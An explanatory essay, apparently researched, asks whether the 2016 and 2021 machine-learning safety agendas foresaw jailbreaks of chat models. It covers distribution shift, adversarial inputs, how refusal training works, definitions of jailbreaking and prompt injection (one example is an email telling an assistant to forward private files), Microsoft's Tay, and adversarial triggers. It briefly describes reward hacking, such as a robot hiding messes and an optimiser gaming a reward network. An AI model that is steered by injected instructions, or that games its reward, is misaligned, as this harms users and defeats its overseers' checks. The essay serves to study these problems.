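# Did the 2016 and 2021 machine-learning safety agendas anticipate jailbreaks of chat models?

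## Distribution shift, adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to do what its safety training should prevent. Developers have tried for years to stop jailbreaks, but *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as vulnerable to them.

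*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems, including robustness to "distributional shift". *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, 2021) grouped rare events and deliberate adversaries under one heading, Robustness. Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. How far the two agendas anticipated jailbreaks of chat models depends partly on the meanings of "distribution shift", "adversarial" and "robust", which researchers use more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

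### Training and deployment distributions

A machine-learning model learns from examples, which researchers usually treat as random draws from a probability distribution. The distribution specifies which inputs occur, how often, and their correct answers. Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the training distribution and p* for the distribution of the data the model is used on. Distribution shift is any difference between the two.

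The 2016 agenda gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings. It will do very badly on noisy ones, and will often be highly confident in its wrong answers. Some of the agenda's authors had seen this happen in systems they trained. The misplaced confidence is a large part of the problem, because a person could check doubtful transcripts if the recogniser flagged them. The agenda therefore says that a model tested on a new distribution, p*, should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for human help. Developers have to achieve both with plenty of labelled data from the training distribution, p₀, and little or none from p*.

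Background noise changes the sound that reaches the microphone without changing what the speaker said. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not. With x for the input and y for the right answer, p₀(x) differs from p*(x) while p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x). Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) give a visual example in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, in which a classifier trained to recognise chairs and bikes in photographs may fail to recognise them in paintings, though people do so easily.

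The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, in which each training example is weighted in proportion to p*(x)/p₀(x). If noisy recordings make up 1% of a speech recogniser's training set and half of its input in use, each noisy recording gets a weight of 50 and each clean one about 0.5. When p₀ and p* lie far apart, a few examples carry enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. If the training set has no noisy recordings, there is nothing to reweight. Amodei and colleagues also call the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable, since testing it would require correct answers for examples from p*. A system that relies on such an assumption can fail without warning if the assumption is false.

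### Adversarial inputs and the worst case

Distribution shift is benign if nobody introduced it in order to make the model fail, however much damage it does. Traffic noise on a phone call that a speech recogniser has to transcribe is an example. An adversarial input is one that somebody chose in order to make the model fail.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the study of adversarial inputs back to theoretical work in 1988 and research on spam filters in 2004. Modern research began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues found effective ways to construct these inputs. An attacker could make an image classifier put a picture in a class of the attacker's choosing by changing the picture too slightly for a person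 to notice. Researchers later got vision systems to read stop signs as speed-limit signs.

An altered picture of a stop sign is still a picture of a stop sign, so the attack looks much like covariate shift, because the input changes but the right answer does not. It differs from traffic noise in the origin of p*, since an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails and submits those, while noise does not depend on the recogniser's weaknesses.

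Two measures of error show the difference. Let the loss, ℓ(f(x), y), be a number for how bad model f's answer to input x is when the right answer is y.

- Average-case risk is the expected loss over the deployment distribution: E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with x and y drawn from p*.
- Worst-case risk is the largest loss over the inputs that an attacker may choose: the maximum of ℓ(f(x), y) over all x in a set A of permitted inputs.

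Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and we count each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Its average-case risk is 0.000001, which would be excellent for most products. But if an attacker can find and submit one of the failing inputs, the worst-case risk is 1. Halving the failure rate would halve the average-case risk, but the worst-case risk would still be 1 if the attacker could find one of the remaining failing inputs.

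Some training methods aim for something between average-case and worst-case risk. Liu and colleagues describe distributionally robust optimisation, in which the developer minimises the largest risk over a set Q of distributions. A well-known variant divides the data into groups and trains for the group with the highest loss. This matters when, for example, nearly all the waterbirds in a training set appear over water, because a classifier may learn to judge the bird by the background and then do badly on the few waterbirds that stand on land. The choice of Q determines the kind of robustness the developer is aiming for. If Q contains only p*, the developer minimises average-case risk. If Q contains every distribution over the inputs in A, the largest risk comes from the distribution that puts all its weight on the single worst input, so the developer minimises worst-case risk. This is a good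 mathematical reason to treat benign shift and attack as related, but whether a method that works for a small Q also helps with a large one is an empirical question.

The contents of A depend on the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along these lines. An attacker may want to disrupt a service, corrupt its output, extract private data or, with generative models, get round the owner's restrictions on use. Some attackers can only send queries to the model, while others can tamper with its training data or the documents it reads. An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", meaning full information about the model, to "black-box", meaning little more than the interface open to any customer. An adaptive attacker also knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response.

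Robustness claims are hard to interpret without these details. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. This doesn't really happen with benign shift, because traffic noise does not get worse in response to a better speech recogniser.

### How a chat model is made

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. It gains most of its knowledge and skills at this stage, including some that the developer does not want people to use. In later stages, the developer shapes how the model responds by training it to imitate good answers, then training it further on comparisons between better and worse answers and on rewards. Safety training is the part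 of these later stages that teaches the model to decline harmful requests.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers released the data and code for every stage. The larger version was first pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Pretraining and two shorter stages that extended it took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. Safety was only one concern in those nine days, and it has a single row in a results table that otherwise covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge and chat.

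Safety training can look successful even when refusals make up a small share of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the simplest method, in which the developer mixes ordinary requests and their answers with harmful requests and refusals, then trains the model to reproduce all the responses token by token. The paper cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to around 95% of toxic prompts.

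*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports compliance rates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. After training with 256 safety examples whose answers contained only a statement of refusal, the model complied with 3% and 2% of the harmful requests in two test sets. It also complied with fewer than half of the requests in two other sets, which contain harmless questions that sound dangerous. With 2,048 such examples, compliance fell to 1% or less on the harmful requests and to 16% and 20% on the harmless ones. With 256 examples whose answers gave a reason instead of a statement of refusal, the model complied with 71% and 60% of the harmless requests, but also with 6% of the harmful requests in one of the sets.

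These figures suggest that a few hundred refusals teach a model more about how dangerous requests look than about what makes them dangerous. They also measure only average-case behavior. The harmful test requests are mostly straightforward, so a low compliance rate doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately looks for a harmful request the model will answer.

A chat model thus has, in effect, two training distributions, a vast one that gives it its abilities and a much narrower one that teaches it when to decline. A request can fall well inside the first but outside the second. When the model fails to decline such a request though it should, researchers call the failure mismatched generalization. They distinguish it from competing objectives, where training to be helpful conflicts with training to be safe.

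### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker transforms a harmful request P, which the model would normally refuse, into a different prompt, T(P), and submits that instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the response with P because T(P) may no longer resemble it. In covariate-shift terms, the wording has changed but the right answer, a refusal, has not. Here, though, the right answer is a policy that the developer chose rather than a fact about the world. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) limits the term to adversarial prompts that target the safety guardrails, whereas adversarial prompts in general may aim to cause any sort of error.

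Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack obtains the forbidden output. This rate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how responses are judged. Early studies often counted any response that did not open with a stock refusal, so a rambling, useless answer could count as a success. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human verdicts on the same responses. On one set of 400 responses, their F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed successes, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. The team behind the best judge had also built that data set, although the same judge came first on a second set from another team. Success rates from papers that use different judges may therefore not be comparable, even for the same attack on the same model.

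In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types the prompt and wants the output. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that the victim is often unclear. If the user extracts a convincing phishing message, the eventual victim is the recipient, who took no part in the conversation.

In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. The instructions turn the model against the user or operator it serves, and the user is often the one harmed. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an inbox in which one email tells the assistant to forward private files to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, which lets an attacker pass off one as the other. They call this attack "indirect" prompt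 injection. They use "direct" prompt injection, which overlaps with jailbreaking, for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the application's designer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) remarks that people often conflate jailbreaking with prompt injection although the attackers want different things.

The difference also affects the defence. Forwarding a file is legitimate when the user asks for it, so training a model to decline harmful requests may not make it decline this one. The model would have to identify whose instruction it is following. A jailbreak tests safety training more directly, because the model should refuse the request whoever makes it.

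The first question is whether the 2016 or 2021 agenda anticipated that users would talk deployed chat models out of their safeguards, or whether the agendas named only a broad class of failure into which jailbreaks can be fitted afterwards. The second is whether it was wise to group harmless distribution shift with deliberate attacks, given that only attacks are aimed at the model's weaknesses.

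## What the 2016 and 2021 agendas say

### Accidents in the 2016 agenda

The 2016 agenda, by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, is about accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from designing an AI system badly. In an accident, a designer deploys a system for a particular task and the system does something harmful instead. Amodei and colleagues trace these accidents to a wrong objective, carelessness about the learning process, or other implementation mistakes.

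A jailbreak could just about count as an accident under this definition, because the developer did not intend the chat model to explain how to build a weapon, and poor design may be the reason it did. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the designer's work went wrong, and none of its categories includes another person who wants the harmful result.

The running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is a fictional robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or cover up a mess because its reward depends on the messes it can see. In both cases the designer chose the wrong objective. The robot might also throw away something valuable because it cannot keep asking people what belongs to them, or experiment with mopping by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The last of the five problems is distribution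 shift, where the objective is right but the robot's training data do not cover its situation.

Section 7 of the agenda, on distribution shift, opens with the example of people who fly an aeroplane or look after children for the first time. They will make mistakes, but they can at least recognise their own ignorance. The section sets a similar goal for models, which should often perform well and should detect when they don't. A cleaning robot fails in both respects if it has learned to clean factory floors with harsh materials and then uses them in an office. It might also try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before. A speech recogniser that performs badly on noisy recordings fails in the same way. No one in these examples is trying to make the system fail.

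The first demand is too weak for jailbreaks because of the word "often". Suppose a chat model responds correctly to 99% of strange prompts and its failures are independent. A user who tried 100 such prompts at random would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, and people who write jailbreaks do better than random choice. The second demand applies to jailbreaks more easily. A model that recognised it could not handle a strange input could decline or call for a human, whether the input came from bad luck or from an attacker. But an attacker can also look for inputs on which the model is wrong and confident.

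### Language models and learned safety checks

In the only sentence about language models in Section 7, Amodei and colleagues write that such a model "could output offensive text that it confidently believes is non-problematic". The same sentence describes a classifier that gives a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it. In both cases the model misjudges its own output, and the people who receive it did not want it to be wrong or offensive.

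A jailbreak differs on both points because the user deliberately seeks the forbidden output, and the model need not mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one. When competing objectives are the cause, the model might classify the answer correctly if asked, yet still give it because its training to be helpful prevailed. The sentence anticipates that language models would produce text their developers did not want, but not that users would draw it out on purpose.

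In the same paragraph, Amodei and colleagues come closer to describing the way many jailbreaks work. They warn that safety checks that depend on trained models may "fail silently and unpredictably" when real-world data differ enough from the training data. Their example is a robot that relies on its vision system to decide whether a route is clear. A chat model's tendency to refuse is also a learned safety check, and mismatched generalization is a silent failure of that check. Amodei and colleagues describe this mechanism, but they do not apply it to refusals or consider someone who searches for the data on which the check fails.

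"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) probably gives language so little space because it treats machines that act as the most dangerous. It says that systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, have "relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with systems that control industrial processes. A chat model that answers a question about explosives only produces text, and any physical harm depends on what the reader does next, so by this reasoning it would have looked fairly safe.

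The authors' publicity for the paper had the same emphasis. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Amodei explained distribution shift with three examples: speech recognisers that fail on accents or noise, the factory robot in an office, and a Google photo system that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He blamed the last partly on training photographs that showed mostly white people. He also said researchers should, for now, stick to the kinds of systems people had already built. When he listed the social effects of AI that deserved attention, he named internet security separately from the risk of systems doing things their designers did not intend.

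### Where the 2016 agenda puts attackers

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cites work on adversarial inputs by Szegedy and colleagues and thanks Ian Goodfellow, another leading researcher on the subject, for discussions. But it discusses adversarial inputs only in Section 4, on reward hacking, and not in Section 7, on robustness to distributional change.

Section 4 starts with the difficulty of writing down a reward for an abstract goal. A designer who cannot define "a clean office" in code may train a neural network to recognise one and reward the robot based on the network's output. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, so the network will give high scores to some scenes of a dirty office, and a robot that learns by seeking high scores may find them. The designer could make the network harder to fool, for instance by training it on adversarial inputs, but the authors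 expect this to solve only part of the problem. In this argument, the robot itself is the adversary, though it is only maximising the reward it was given and not trying to do harm.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions human attackers in Section 8, which lists related problems outside the paper's subject: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Under security, Amodei and colleagues ask what a malicious adversary can do to a machine-learning system, and under abuse, how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others. They say that work on these topics is urgent and will probably overlap with work on accidents, so they set attackers aside to divide up the field, not because they thought them unimportant.

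Their references suggest that they had a clearer idea of security than of abuse. They cite six works for security, including one that Steinhardt co-wrote and one on "black-box" attacks, but only an open letter about autonomous weapons for abuse.

Footnote 5 distinguishes security from abuse. Security covers attacks *against* a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recogniser. Abuse covers attacks *by* a system that an adversary controls, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website.

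A jailbreak combines an attack on a legitimate system with the use of that system to harm someone else. The user finds a prompt that defeats the system's safety training, then has it write a phishing message, for instance. The footnote's hacker has to train a system, which takes data, skill and computing power, whereas a jailbreaker uses one that somebody else has trained. Jailbreaks are possible only when a developer gives the public access to a model that can do harmful things and relies on the model to decline. The 2016 agenda does not describe this arrangement. It names both parts of the threat, but as separate problems with separate criminals, and leaves both to other researchers.

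### Long tails in the 2021 agenda

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which they called a "revised and expanded collection" of research problems. Two of the four authors had also co-written the 2016 agenda: Schulman, still at OpenAI, and Steinhardt, who had moved to UC Berkeley. The other two were Dan Hendrycks, also at Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini of Google, who had co-written several papers on how to break defences against adversarial inputs. The group last revised the paper in June 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

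Large language models had already affected the 2021 agenda. In a comment for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks wrote that he had started collecting ideas for the paper five years earlier. He thought a version written the previous autumn would have been far more confused, because adjusting to GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had taken about a year.

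The 2021 agenda has four parts: Robustness (withstanding hazards), Monitoring (identifying hazards), Alignment (steering systems towards human values), and Systemic Safety (dangers in the setting where people use the systems). It lists Robustness among the themes it took from the 2016 agenda and extended. It divides Robustness into a part on rare events and a part on adversaries.

The half on rare events covers the long tail and "Black Swans", which are events outside previous experience that have very large effects. The main example is a self-driving car that has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel, but ignore one that is printed on a shirt, mounted on the side of a bus or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but a driver will eventually meet some of them, and a mistake can be fatal. According to the paper, even petabytes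 of driving data had not solved the problem.

Their other main example is the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and then reacted to one another, briefly erasing about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The authors conclude that software can cause rare events as well as be harmed by them. They ask for systems that are more robust than people, because people also coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

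This goes well beyond distribution shift as the 2016 agenda presents it, but most of the hazards still don't involve an attacker. One suggestion is relevant to chat models. Hendrycks and colleagues want researchers to study "competent errors", in which a system skilfully carries out the wrong routine. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. A jailbroken chat model has a similar fault, since it writes a fluent and useful answer when it should decline. Unlike a jailbreak, though, the booking mistake benefits no one.

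### Adversaries in the 2021 agenda

The other half of Robustness turns from accidents to "carefully crafted and deceptive threats". One example is neural networks that detect intruders or malware, which are useless if an attacker can change the malicious program until the detector lets it through. The section admits that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks.

They also criticise how researchers were studying the problem. Most work assumed that the attacker starts from an ordinary input, x, and may submit only a version, x′, that is very close to it. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the left-hand side is the distance between the two inputs and ε is a small number. With one common choice of distance, no pixel of a picture may change by more than ε. The assumption is convenient because x′ looks the same as x to a person, so the right answer is clearly the same too. In the terms used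 earlier for worst-case risk, the set A of permitted inputs is a small region around each ordinary one.

Real attackers need not respect that limit. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that malware doesn't have to resemble a harmless program, since it only has to get past the detector. Someone trying to get a film past a copyright detector can rotate the picture or distort it in a new way. They therefore call for research on attacks that people can perceive and on attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. In an appendix, they say that adversarial robustness was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, but that robustness to unforeseen adversaries was fairly neglected.

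They also call for more attention to attackers who can submit inputs and see the outputs but cannot access the model's inner workings. They say it might be possible in practice to defend a system against such attackers if the system is not publicly released and the attackers can make few or no queries.

All of this fits jailbreaks well, since they are plainly visible, can take forms the developer never thought of, and require only a chat window. The malware example fits especially well because a jailbreaker can disguise a request in any way that still gets the forbidden answer, just as a malware author can disguise a program in any way that still lets it run. Researchers who followed this passage's advice in 2021 would have studied a threat model much closer to a jailbreaker's than the usual one.

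But the systems under attack are detectors and classifiers, and the attacker wants a wrong label rather than generated text. A detector also does not produce the malware it inspects, whereas a chat model both judges the request and produces the harmful content, so the attacker can exploit its tendency to be helpful as well as its errors of judgement. Language models do not appear anywhere in the adversarial half. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a preview for a general audience, illustrated both halves of Robustness with pictures. The rare events included a pedestrian's reflection and an ambulance in front of a green light, and the attack was a slightly altered image that a network misclassified with high confidence.

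### The case for unifying the two halves

Near the end of their discussion of adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues write that "it may also be possible to unify" it with robustness to rare and unusual events. They reason that a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can do may also withstand the worst accidental events. Their citations for this include *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by the computer-security researchers Ross Anderson and Roger Needham.

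The reasoning holds in one direction. If a model's loss is at most c on every input in A, its average loss is at most c under any distribution over A, whether the distribution comes from an attacker or from natural causes such as weather. But a low average loss does not guarantee a low loss on every input, as the earlier case of a model that fails on one input in a million shows. The bound covers rare events only if A contains them. For example, a model that withstands every tiny change to ordinary photographs of stop signs may still respond to a stop sign on a shirt.

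Hendrycks also suggested the reverse connection, calling robustness to rare events "a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness" in the Alignment Newsletter. He said that researchers still had no classifier that was reliable on atypical inputs even for handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. An attacker can exploit weaknesses on such inputs, so it makes sense to remove them first. This implies that robustness to rare events is necessary for stopping an attacker, but not that it would be enough.

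In the paper's appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues list five kinds of hazard, with "Long Tails" and "Adversaries & Deception" as separate entries, and mark which research problems directly reduce each one. They say work on Black Swans directly reduces long-tail hazards but not adversarial ones, and the reverse for work on adversarial robustness. They add that the hazards overlap, since an attack can cause a rare event. They also say that future adversaries might strike during a rare event, in which case robustness to Black Swans could help against the attack.

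The shared heading therefore did not imply that the two problems have the same solution. In a co-written follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks defines robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards that come from outside the model. Storms, attackers and users with jailbreaks are all external hazards, although a jailbreak is dangerous because of an ability inside the model.

### Careful prompting and malicious use

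The 2021 agenda's closest description of a jailbreak comes under Monitoring, in Section 3.3.2, which is about dangerous abilities that developers do not know their models have. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that GPT-3 learned some arithmetic as it grew, though nobody had explicitly taught it. They also describe how, after the release of a model that links images and text, users found they could get much better pictures by adding the name of a video-game engine to their requests. They predict that future models may, "when prompted carefully", make it easy to produce harmful or illegal content, such as videos of child exploitation, suggestions for evading the law and instructions for building bombs.

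This passage is striking because the paper predates ChatGPT. It mentions bomb instructions, which later became a stock example in jailbreak research, and it describes the same kind of model and the same method of getting at the content, prompting. In the anecdote about the game engine, ordinary users discover by trial and error what a prompt can do.

Section 3.3.2 does not describe a safeguard for the prompt to defeat. It covers abilities that a model's developers have not noticed, and it concludes that a model is hard to deploy safely when they don't know what it can do. With a jailbreak, the developers usually know about the ability and have trained the model not to use it for the wrong people. "Careful prompting" in this section could just mean phrasing a request well enough for a clumsy model to understand it. This was a common difficulty with GPT-3, which often continued a piece of text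 when the user wanted an answer.

A few paragraphs later, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" comes closer to describing jailbreaks. It says developers should prevent or remove dangerous abilities they discover, but warns that it may be hard to tell whether an ability is gone or "merely obfuscated or just removed partially". It also mentions latent abilities that standard prompts would not obviously bring out. Together, these remarks describe a model that seems safe under ordinary testing but still has the dangerous ability, which is what jailbreaks exploit. However, the paper presents this as a difficulty for people inspecting the model and does not predict that users would search for the right prompts for fun.

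In Section 3.1, also under Monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues propose using anomaly detection, which flags inputs or events unlike those seen before, to catch people who misuse machine-learning systems. They mention social manipulation, cyberattacks and research on new weapons. They argue that malicious users have a reason to invent new strategies because developers can more easily recognise and block familiar ones. Such users may even use machine learning to avoid detection.

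That is effectively an adaptive attacker, though the section doesn't use the term, and one who wants to use the system's abilities, unlike the attackers in the section on adversarial robustness. But Section 3.1 is about noticing misuse and does not discuss how a user might get a model to cooperate. In the newsletter, Hendrycks put the idea slightly differently, listing "malicious users who may misalign a model" among what detectors should catch. That phrase could equally describe a jailbreaker or someone who retrains the model.

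The 2021 agenda spreads the elements of a jailbreak across several sections. Section 2.2 covers visible, improvised attacks through queries, Section 3.1 covers malicious users, and Section 3.3.2 covers harmful answers to careful prompts. The agenda does say that its four areas depend on one another, and it recommends layers of protection because any single layer will have holes. Covering malicious users and harmful answers under Monitoring did not mean giving them less importance, since the appendix gives anomaly detection and hidden functionality the highest of three importance ratings and adversarial robustness the middle one. However, the section on adversaries discusses malware and copyright rather than what could go wrong with a chat model.

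### Optimisers as adversaries

In alignment, the third part of the agenda, the adversary is the system being trained. Section 4.3 discusses proxies, the measurable stand-ins that developers use for goals they cannot measure directly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which a system trained to score points never finished the race. It got a high score while going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats.

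Amodei and colleagues had made the same connection with adversarial inputs in their discussion of reward hacking. Suppose a neural network estimates the real value U(x) of an outcome x as U(x) + e(x), where e(x) is the network's error. A second system that searches for the x with the highest estimate will favour good outcomes, but also outcomes for which e(x) is large and positive. If it can search widely enough, it may choose a worthless outcome that the network badly overrates. The developer therefore needs a network whose errors stay small even on inputs chosen to exploit them, a property called adversarial robustness.

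In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained how each research problem relates to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The paper had kept that topic in the background because its intended readers, the wider machine-learning community, might have dismissed it. His reason for caring about adversarial robustness was that it "is needed for proxy gaming". The paper's section on adversarial robustness is mainly about human attackers, but when Hendrycks explained the long-term stakes, the adversary he had in mind was another machine.

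An optimiser and a jailbreaker both search for inputs that a trained model misjudges. The optimiser is part of the developer's own system, selects only for a high score, and may be able to try millions of candidates during training. A jailbreaker is an outsider who wants a particular answer and may need to get it only once. Developers can protect a reward network from an optimiser by checking the results and changing the training before release, but a jailbreaker starts work after the product is in use.

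The difference also affects which experiments seem worthwhile. In the follow-up post, Hendrycks repeats the argument about optimisers and adds that the systems that monitor for destructive behaviour must themselves withstand attack. He then explains that researchers often study adversarial robustness with images because attacks on vision models were stronger than attacks on text models. Attackers of vision models can use gradient descent, which calculates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error, while attackers of text models often could not. Since he expected attacks to grow stronger as models became more intelligent, he preferred to practise against the strongest ones available. This is a sensible way to prepare for a powerful optimiser, but less obviously a way to prepare for people who type requests into a chat window. He also criticises the field in the same post because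 little knowledge seemed to pass between research on images and research on text.

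## Attacks on chatbots known before each agenda appeared

Describing a failure that newspapers have already reported takes no foresight. The 2016 agenda came out in June of that year, three months after members of the public got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. By the time the first version of the 2021 agenda came out in September 2021, researchers had also attacked language models with computer-generated phrases and paid people to provoke chatbots into offensive replies.

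### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

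A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" for the offensive tweets of the company's chatbot Tay, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. One of their methods was to tell Tay to repeat what they said, which it did, as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) explained. But eWeek described Tay as parroting users only at first and later producing offensive remarks of its own.

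Microsoft had expected some abuse. Lee wrote in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before launch. The stress tests aimed to make talking to Tay a positive experience, a different aim from finding out what a hostile user could make it say. Lee admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

Microsoft also had earlier success with a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which it released in China in 2014, as Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts. Fortune put XiaoIce's users on the social network Weibo at 15 million. Their use gave much stronger evidence about how a chatbot behaves with people who enjoy its company than about how it behaves with people who want to embarrass its maker. Microsoft chose Twitter as the best place to find a large number of testers, according to TechRadar's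 *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*, so the public launch was in effect Tay's first serious test against attackers.

MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* reprinted Lee's conclusion that Microsoft "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". Anyone who read this in March 2016 knew that some users would attack a public chatbot for fun, in ordinary language, and that a large company's preparations might miss their method.

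Like people who jailbreak chat models, Tay's users wanted output that its developer was trying to prevent. But Tay had not gone through safety training, so they did not have to overcome a learned tendency to refuse. They also gained only amusement and publicity, since they already knew the slurs they got it to repeat.

Amodei and colleagues do not mention Tay in the 2016 agenda or its 170 references. They had time to add it, since they last accessed two of the web pages they cite on 13 June, eleven weeks after Lee's apology. Tay may well have prompted their remark about a language model that outputs offensive text. If so, they described an attack as an accident by leaving out the users who provoked the text.

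### Security research before June 2016

The 2016 agenda does cite research on hostile users of systems other than chatbots. The oldest of its six references on security, *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010) by Marco Barreno and colleagues, classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they take place. "Causative" attacks tamper with the data a system learns from, while "exploratory" attacks, which include jailbreaks, look for inputs that the trained system handles badly. The paper illustrates the scheme with attacks on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter. Tay's users seem to have made both kinds of attack, since some taught it offensive remarks and others had it repeat them.

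Nicolas Papernot and colleagues (2016) showed that an exploratory attack needs little access to its target. They attacked an image classifier that a company offered over the internet, and could see only the label it gave to each picture they submitted. They used those labels to train an imitation of the classifier, then designed adversarial inputs to fool it. The real classifier mislabeled 84% of these inputs. Anh Nguyen and colleagues (2015) produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people but that a neural network identified as familiar objects with over 99% confidence.

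The other three references concern bad data. In two papers from 2015, Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu worked out how an attacker could choose training examples to do the most damage. In one of these, the target is a program that sorts documents into topics, and the attacker alters a few documents so that the program reports the topics the attacker wants. Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Moses Charikar (2016) studied websites that rely on ratings from the public, and showed how to find good items even when most raters are unreliable or malicious.

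None of the six works is about a conversational system. But anyone who had read Papernot and colleagues and followed the news about Tay had good reason to expect that the public would attack chatbots and that learned safeguards would be vulnerable to people who could query them. Amodei and colleagues had enough examples to discuss hostile users of chatbots. They more likely left the subject out because they had decided to leave attackers to other researchers than because they were unaware of the problem.

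### Attacks on language systems from 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested systems that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not change the correct answer. The average score of 16 published systems, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. When the added words did not have to be grammatical, the average for four systems fell to 7%.

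The added sentence is visible to any reader, so this was already a perceptible attack of the kind that the 2021 agenda would later recommend studying. However, the attacker was trying to cause a wrong answer, and the systems had no information to withhold.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, described attacks closer to those on chat models. The researchers used a computer search to find short strings of words, called triggers, that cause a failure when added to almost any input. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one trigger cut a model's accuracy on one class of examples from about 90% to under 1%. Other triggers got GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to write racist text even when the rest of the prompt had nothing to do with race.

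The search used gradients, which had also made attacks on vision models so strong. Wallace and colleagues needed full access to one model to find a trigger, but the trigger often worked on other models too. Strong automated attacks on text existed by 2019, which weakens Hendrycks's later case for studying robustness mainly with images. But GPT-2 had no safety training, so the triggers changed what it wrote without overcoming any refusal.

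For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Wallace and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that about 600 were word-for-word copies from its training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. The attack required only the ability to query the model. Carlini therefore knew from his own work, the year before he co-wrote the 2021 agenda, that outsiders could extract information from a language model that its developers would want to keep private.

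### People paid to attack chatbots

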